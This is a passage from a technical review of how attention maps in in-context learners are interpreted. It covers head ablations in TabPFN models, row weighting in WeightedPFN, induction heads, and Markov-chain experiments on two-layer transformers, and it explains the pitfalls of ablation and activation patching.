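The vote averages six heads, and although Biloš and colleagues say that no single head dominates it, their figures for TabPFNv2 show large differences between heads. On ten datasets, the correlation with the model's predictions averaged 0.93 for head 0's vote alone. For head 4's vote it averaged 0.19 and was negative on three of the datasets, so a plot of head 4 alone would often show attention on rows with the wrong label. Yet removing any one head from layer 9 lowered accuracy by at most 3.9 points, so the model keeps most of its accuracy without head 0, even though that head's vote closely tracks the predictions.

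*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* reports the effect of removing single feature-attention heads from the regression version of TabPFN-2.5. Feature attention can't identify context points, but the results test whether concentrated attention is a sign of importance. On one task, $y=a\cdot b+c$ with three random inputs, heads 0 and 2 in layer 0 both had sharply concentrated attention, with entropies of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing head 2 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing any other head at its most important layer. Removing head 0 from layer 0 had almost no effect.

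The layer where a head seems to matter most also depends on the test. The study used activation patching, which runs the model on altered inputs and restores one internal quantity from a run on the original inputs. Restoring head 2 helped most in layer 6, but removing it did the most harm in layer 0. On a second task, where the label was the square of the sum of 50 inputs, removing head 2 did the most harm in layer 16. The study used only two artificial tasks, so it isn't clear whether task difficulty or something else explains the shift between tasks.

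Restoring a layer's entire internal state is less informative. When the study copied this state from the original run, the prediction recovered almost completely at every layer. Biloš and colleagues got the same result for the three layers of TabPFNv2 that they tested. We should expect this because the later layers then receive exactly what they received in the original run, so the recovery doesn't show that the restored layer did anything important.

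### Setting a row's weight in every layer

The vote uses weights from one layer, and the uniform test changes the weights for all rows together. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* shows how to change the attention a single context row receives throughout the model. Its method, WeightedPFN, applies the row weights mentioned earlier in every head and layer of TabPFN-3.5. Giving row $i$ a weight of $W_i$ is the same as adding $\ln W_i$ to its attention score, so the attention weights still sum to 1.

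In the earlier wave example, with three crest points and one trough point, the prediction is 0.66. Giving the trough point $W=2$ lowers it to 0.55, $W=0.5$ raises it to 0.73, and $W=0$ gives 0.80, the same as removing the point. In a deep model, a row with $W=0$ can't affect a target through other context rows either, because their attention to it is also zero. If its weight were zero only in the last layer, it could still affect the target through those rows.

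The method is meant to correct for missing data, not to explain predictions. If people with high incomes are less likely to report them, each high income in the table should count for more. The paper's tests cover 110 regression and 156 classification datasets with artificially missing data. WeightedPFN did best when the chance that a value was missing depended on the label, while ordinary TabPFN-3.5 did best when it depended only on the features or on nothing. This makes sense because in those last two cases missing data don't change the relationship between features and labels, so weights correct nothing and can add noise.

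These results show that a model can learn to use such weights, but not that the attention in the released TabPFN-3.5 already measures how much each row counts, because WeightedPFN was trained further on 12,800 synthetic datasets. The paper explains a single layer as kernel averaging, but its theoretical analysis treats the layers of a deep transformer as successive steps of a fitting procedure. The same attention formula is compatible with both descriptions.

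Because a row's weight can change gradually, an analyst could lower $W_i$ from 1 to 0 for all the context points at the target's phase, instead of removing them at once, and see how the prediction changes. In WeightedPFN, the result would describe the retrained model. The original TabPFN-3.5 was not trained with fractional weights, but a weight of 0 is equivalent to a shorter context, apart from preprocessing, so the result at 0 would still be reliable.

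## Tracing heads in small transformers trained from scratch

Small transformers trained on artificial tasks are easier to check than TabPFN. Nobody knows which algorithm TabPFN runs, so researchers can judge a surrogate rule for it only by how well it reproduces the model's predictions. With an artificial task, researchers decide how to generate the data, so they can write down the best possible predictor and several worse ones, then compare the model with each. Once they know which algorithm fits, they can work out what information it needs from the context and check whether the attention map matches. A two-layer model also has few enough parts that they can remove or replace each one.

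Most of these experiments use sequences of symbols instead of points on a curve. The earlier symbols are the context, and the model predicts the next one.

### The induction head

Suppose the sequence so far is C, A, B, D, A. The last time A occurred, B followed it, so B is a sensible guess for the next symbol. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers can make this guess:

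1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the position before it and copies that symbol into the current token. The token at position 3 then holds its own symbol, B, and a record that A came before it.
2. At position 5, the query of a later head, the induction head, matches keys that record a preceding A. It therefore attends to position 3.
3. The induction head copies the B from position 3, which makes B more likely as the next symbol.

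| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | C | A | B | D | A |
| Predecessor recorded by the earlier head | none | C | A | B | D |
| Weight from position 5 in the induction head | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The prediction of B depends on position 2 as well as position 3, but the last row of the later map shows only the use of position 3. If the A at position 2 became an E, position 3 would no longer record a preceding A, so the induction head would find no match and the model would no longer predict B. The symbol at position 2 determines where the head reads, by changing the key at position 3, but adds nothing to what the head copies.

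Olsson and colleagues tested this account by changing the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \lambda k_j+(1-\lambda)k_{j-1},$$

where the model learns $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each head. This gives a single layer the information that normally takes two. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models never show the sudden improvement on this measure that deeper models show early in training. With mixed keys, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the in-context learning.

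Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by two measurable properties. On repeated random text, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output raises the probability of that token. A head can show the first property much more strongly than the second. In a 40-layer language model, one head that helps with translation scored 0.85 for attending to the right place but only 0.20 for copying. They guess that later layers process its output further. Its attention map would look like a series of successful lookups, even where the head does not directly promote the word it attends to.

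A numeric in-context learner needs the first step only if inputs and labels are separate tokens, as in one of von Oswald and colleagues' experiments. A transformer neural process receives each input and its label as one token, so a single layer could match the input and read the label.

### One flat map, several algorithms

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, from December 2024, used a task with several known solutions. The task was based on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The researchers drew between 4 and 2,048 chains with ten states each, and trained two-layer transformers on sequences 512 states long, each generated from one of these chains.

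The paper compares the models with four algorithms. Unigram inference predicts each state according to its frequency in the sequence so far. Bigram inference uses only the counts of states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The two retrieval algorithms estimate which chains from training the sequence resembles, then predict with those chains' transition probabilities. One bases its estimate on unigram counts and the other on bigram counts.

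For example, suppose there are three states and the context is A, B, A, B, A, C, A. The model has trained on two chains. In one, A leads to B 90% of the time and to C 10% of the time, and in the other these figures are reversed. B and C always lead back to A.

| Algorithm | Probability of A next | Probability of B next | Probability of C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
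| Bigram inference | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Unigram or bigram retrieval | 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Bigram inference gives A some probability because it adds one to each count. The retrieval algorithms give the same result here because every B or C follows an A, but they can differ on other chains.

In this paper, "retrieval" means recalling a trained chain from the parameters. Context retrieval means finding relevant examples in the input. The closest algorithm in the paper is bigram inference, which looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The paper's terms are therefore misleading when compared with the attention maps, because bigram inference has a map with peaks on particular context positions, while bigram retrieval has a nearly flat map in the second layer.

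The researchers plotted maps from one model, trained on 64 chains, at several points in training:

| Training step | Algorithm that fits the predictions | First-layer map | Second-layer map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Mostly uniform | Uniform |
| 189 | Unigram inference | Spread over most positions | Mostly uniform |
| 855 | Bigram inference | Almost only the previous state | Peaks just after earlier occurrences of the current state |
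| 110,133 | Bigram retrieval | Previous state and partly the current one | Mostly uniform |

The flat second-layer map is consistent with an untrained model, a model that counts states, and a model that recalls a chain from its parameters. The first-layer map distinguishes the recalling model from the other two, but it can't distinguish the untrained model from the counting model. Their predictions can, because an untrained model's predictions don't follow the frequencies in the context.

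The plots also scale each row by its largest weight. In a uniform row of 256 positions, every weight is 0.004, but every cell gets the same colour as the peak of a sharp row. The colours show how weights compare within a row, but not whether any position received much weight.

This model has one head per layer, which makes its attention maps much easier to interpret than those of most models in practical use. With several heads per layer, the researchers would have had to decide which one mattered, and an algorithm might have spanned several of them.

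The paper identifies the algorithm mainly from the model's predictions. Shuffling the context preserves the frequency of each state but destroys the transitions, so it should affect only the bigram algorithms. To test for recall, the researchers gave the model sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random ones.

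They also looked for stored chains in the second layer's MLP by finding the neurons whose outputs came closest to each set of transition probabilities. With 4 trained chains, the average mismatch (KL divergence, 0 for identical distributions) was 0.09 for trained chains and 0.17 for new ones. With 64 chains, the number used for the maps above, it was 0.11 and 0.13, which is much weaker evidence of storage. The MLP is still the right place to look, because an attention map can't show what a feed-forward network has stored. The paper calls its attention maps "consistent" with the proposed algorithms and leaves causal tests to later work.

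### Tracing the circuits

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, from April 2026, ran such tests on nearly the same task, with 8 to 1,024 chains and sequences of up to 256 states. It found the same four regimes but describes them in terms of memorising or generalising rather than retrieval or inference.

The paper combines the effective number of attended positions with measures of where the attention weight falls. In both unigram regimes, the first layer's attention is diffuse and gathers the frequencies of the states. In one regime, a single MLP can then turn these frequencies directly into a prediction, while in the other, two MLPs can combine them with the current state to recall a stored chain. In both bigram regimes, the first layer's attention concentrates on the previous state. These regimes differ in the second layer, where attention is focused under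 bigram inference and diffuse under recall.

Even a focused head can put little weight on each position. With ten equally common states, the current state has about 26 earlier occurrences in a sequence of 256. If the head spreads its weight evenly over the positions that follow those occurrences, each gets only about 0.04, or ten times the uniform weight.

To find out which connections the models needed, the researchers divided each model into 23 connections between its parts, treating the queries, keys and values of each attention layer separately. They ran the model on 512 sequences and saved the vector that passed along each connection. Then they replaced these vectors with their average over the sequences, one connection at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections whose replacement changed the predictions by more than a set threshold formed a first version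 of the circuit.

Connections that matter individually may not work as a group, so the researchers next replaced all the omitted connections together. They also tried adding and removing single connections. Three of the four circuits needed small corrections. For bigram inference, they removed one connection. They also restored the connection from the second attention layer to the output, which the one-at-a-time test had missed, because it improved the circuit considerably. After these changes, the circuits kept much of the original performance.

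The circuit for bigram inference contained an induction head, as expected, but most of the information for its queries, keys and values passed through the first MLP. An induction head can work without this step, so knowing the algorithm was not enough to determine the path this information took.

The bigram recall circuit works differently. The first attention layer and MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state $s_n$:

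$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n),$$

where $\hat\pi_n$ is the predicted distribution over next states. The paper calls $\varphi_n$ a task vector. This is the structure of a conditional neural process, and the flat map correctly shows that the model uses the whole context about equally.

The researchers used activation patching to confirm the role of the task vector. They ran the model on sequences from two trained chains, then copied the second attention layer's output from one run into the other. The model switched to the transition probabilities of the chain that supplied the vector, so information about the chain must pass through this diffuse attention layer. Simple decoders trained on the task vectors suggested that the vectors mainly encode how probable each trained chain is, rather than the transition frequencies.

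However, diffuse attention doesn't imply recall. The researchers tested a reduced model that could only average. After training on enough chains, it performed nearly optimal bigram inference on new ones, provided that its task vector had at least about 100 entries, one for each possible transition. They then forced uniform attention in the second layer of the full transformer and still found all four regimes when its task vectors were about that size. Bigram inference can therefore occur with a flat map, so even models that use the correct algorithm can have different maps.

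### Maps that change during training

In these experiments, the symbol or chain the model needs is either in the context or in its parameters. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied a problem that requires information from both. Each of three tasks assigns labels at random to 64 classes of item. The model receives four labelled examples from one task and then a target, usually from a class that isn't among the examples. The model can't solve this by copying a label from the context. It has to use the examples to identify the task and then recall the target's label under that task.

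A two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned this in three stages, separated by sudden increases in accuracy:

| Stage | Accuracy | Main pattern in first layer | Main pattern in second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Target attends to itself | Target attends to itself |
| 2 | About 75% | Target attends to context labels | Target attends to itself |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its item | Target attends to context labels |

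In the first stage, the model ignores the examples and can do little better than choose among the three labels it has stored for the target. In the second stage, it uses the context labels without matching them to their items. By the third stage, the first layer has joined each label to its item, and the target can attend to complete examples.

In the second stage, a bright cell in the attention map can point to the wrong answer. Minegishi and colleagues analysed a simpler version with two tasks, in which every class has its own label and no class appears twice. Suppose the target's label is red under one task and blue under the other. If blue already belongs to another item in the context, the target must be red. The model attends to blue to rule it out, so someone who assumed that it copies the label it attends to would wrongly predict blue.

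With $K$ classes and four examples, the wrong candidate appears in the context with probability $4/(K-1)$. The model then knows the answer, and otherwise it has to guess between two labels, so its expected accuracy is

$$\frac12+\frac{2}{K-1}.$$

This gives 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Models restricted to the second stage's attention pattern matched these figures almost exactly. In the main task, the researchers also shuffled the labels among the context items. Accuracy on the shuffled examples rose at about the time the second stage began, which is consistent with a model that uses the labels in the context but not how they are paired with items.

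For further evidence, the researchers trained models with only one stage's attention pattern available. Each model levelled off at that stage's accuracy, and the one with the third pattern reached 100% without intermediate plateaus. This shows that each pattern is enough to reach its stage's accuracy if a model trains with it from the start. It doesn't show that the original model depended on that pattern alone, because the researchers trained new models instead of removing parts from the original.

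With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly. One head kept the first stage's pattern while the other developed the third stage's. Around step 30,000, the second head's maps resembled those of the second stage, but this change was not visible in the accuracy curve.

Attention maps can also lag behind changes inside a model. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* analyses a simplified transformer in which two quantities are mainly responsible for forming an induction head. One, $\delta$, is added to the first-layer score of the previous position, and the other controls the match in the second layer. They reinforce each other, and once both are large enough the error falls abruptly. The early growth of $\delta$ barely shows in the map because of the softmax. With 256 positions and otherwise equal scores, $\delta=1$ gives the previous position a weight of only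 0.01, $\delta=3$ gives 0.07, and a weight of 0.9 needs a $\delta$ of about 7.7.

The random start of training also matters. The researchers trained 64 copies of the model on 94 chains, which is near the boundary between two regimes. Some copies soon formed an induction head, while others still had none after 50,000 steps. With somewhat more chains, a model could form an induction head and later replace it with recall, so its second-layer map would go from flat to focused and back to flat. The researchers estimate that this stops happening above about 7,000 chains, extrapolating from models trained on fewer.

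### Removing heads and copying activations

When an experimenter removes a head to test whether its map matters, the result depends on what they put in place of the head's output. Suppose a prediction is the sum of two heads' outputs. The first head outputs 5 in every run. The second outputs 1 in this run and averages 0 over many runs.

| Replacement for the head's output | Change from replacing head 1 | Change from replacing head 2 |
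|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | −1 |
| Average over many runs | 0 | −1 |
| Output from a run where head 2 writes −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Output from a run where head 2 writes 1 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing a head's output with zeros makes the first head look much more important, although it carries no information about the context. Replacing the output with its average, or with the output from another run, shows that it carries none. With outputs from other runs, though, the effect of replacing the second head depends on which run the output comes from, so the experimenter needs to use many runs.

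A replacement can also create an internal state that never occurred in training. Zero may be far from the head's normal outputs. An average is usually closer, but the task vectors for different Markov chains form separate clusters late in training, and their average may lie between them. If predictions then get much worse, the cause may be the lost information or a later layer handling an unfamiliar input badly. Making attention uniform in TabPFNv2 raises the same doubt.

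Other heads may hide the effect of removing one. Olsson and colleagues warn that two similar heads can mask each other's importance, partly because of the normalisation before the output. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the entry that carries the answer, another entry holds 1, and normalisation scales the vector to length 1. The answer's entry is then 0.89. Removing either head lowers it to 0.71, but removing both lowers it to 0. The single removals add up to a loss of 0.37, less than half the joint loss of 0.89. A later head could also write more when an earlier head's output is missing, which would make the earlier head seem less important than it is in an ordinary run.

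MLPs also make it harder to interpret the effect of removing a head. In a model without MLPs, the heads' contributions to the output are nearly additive. An MLP can combine a head's output with other information, so the effect of removing the head includes the loss of whatever the MLP would have computed from it. Olsson and colleagues therefore treat their removals as strong evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models, but only suggestive evidence for small models with MLPs.

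Activation patching avoids some of these problems because the replacement comes from a real run. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs and copies one internal quantity from the first run into the second, without changing the second input. If the second prediction moves towards the first, the copied quantity carries information that distinguishes the two inputs.

Copying a head's activations between an original run and one with corrupted labels can give different results depending on the direction. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, restoring one of them in the corrupted run repairs the prediction completely, while corrupting it in the original run changes nothing. The head therefore looks decisive in the first test and irrelevant in the second. Both results are correct, because the head is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary.

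Patching can also combine genuine parts in unusual ways. In the Markov experiment, the current state comes from one run and the task vector from another, which is fairly safe because the same ten states occur in every chain. Copying between waves with different periods would be riskier, because the target's own features would indicate one period and the copied output another.

In a model that learns periodic functions in context, an experimenter can keep the context fixed and copy only a head's attention weights from one target to another. For example, the weights might be copied from a target halfway down a slope to a target at a crest. If the head looks up labels by phase, this should move the prediction at the crest towards the labels on the slope. Weights copied from a target at another crest should change the prediction little. Unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace searched for, these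 come from the trained model itself. A small effect would not show whether another head had supplied the same labels.

### From small models to large ones

The evidence becomes weaker as models grow. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and removed heads more than 50,000 times, but they had no removal results for their full-scale models. For those, they relied on induction heads appearing at the same time as most in-context learning, and on examples of heads that did more than literal copying. One head in a 40-layer model found earlier lines that followed the same abstract pattern as the current one, and placed about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. These examples make a general role for induction heads plausible. But some large models had as few as 15 saved versions, so the timing is not very precise. Learning to combine information across layers could also produce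 induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

Minegishi and colleagues looked for their patterns in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, using 872 film-review sentences. Attention from labels to their own reviews was stronger in early layers, and attention from the target to the labels was stronger in later layers, the same order as in their small model. However, they averaged over all the heads in each layer and did not intervene. A model with a quite different algorithm might also need to read a review before using its label, so the similarity is weak evidence of how GPT2-XL computes its answer.

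The boundaries between regimes don't transfer to larger models either. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* reports that when the model was four times wider, bigram inference appeared only with 16 times as many chains. The paper attributes this to larger models memorising more easily. We therefore can't use the number of training tasks in a small experiment to tell whether a large in-context learner recalls tasks or works them out from the context.

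The input format matters too. When the same researchers put each transition into a single token in another experiment, the model no longer needed a head to assemble it, and the unigram retrieval regime disappeared. Transformer neural processes are closer to this version, so we shouldn't expect their first-layer maps to show the line of previous-token attention seen in language models.

The counterexamples from small transformers apply to larger models more readily than the circuits do. A two-layer model is enough to prove that a flat attention map can accompany an essential computation, and extra layers or heads would not make such a map easier to interpret. TabICLv2 resembles the averaging circuit in the Markov models because it has flat maps and a class-average rule. To show that it uses the same mechanism, researchers would have to copy its pooled vectors between tables and check whether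 the predictions changed to match.
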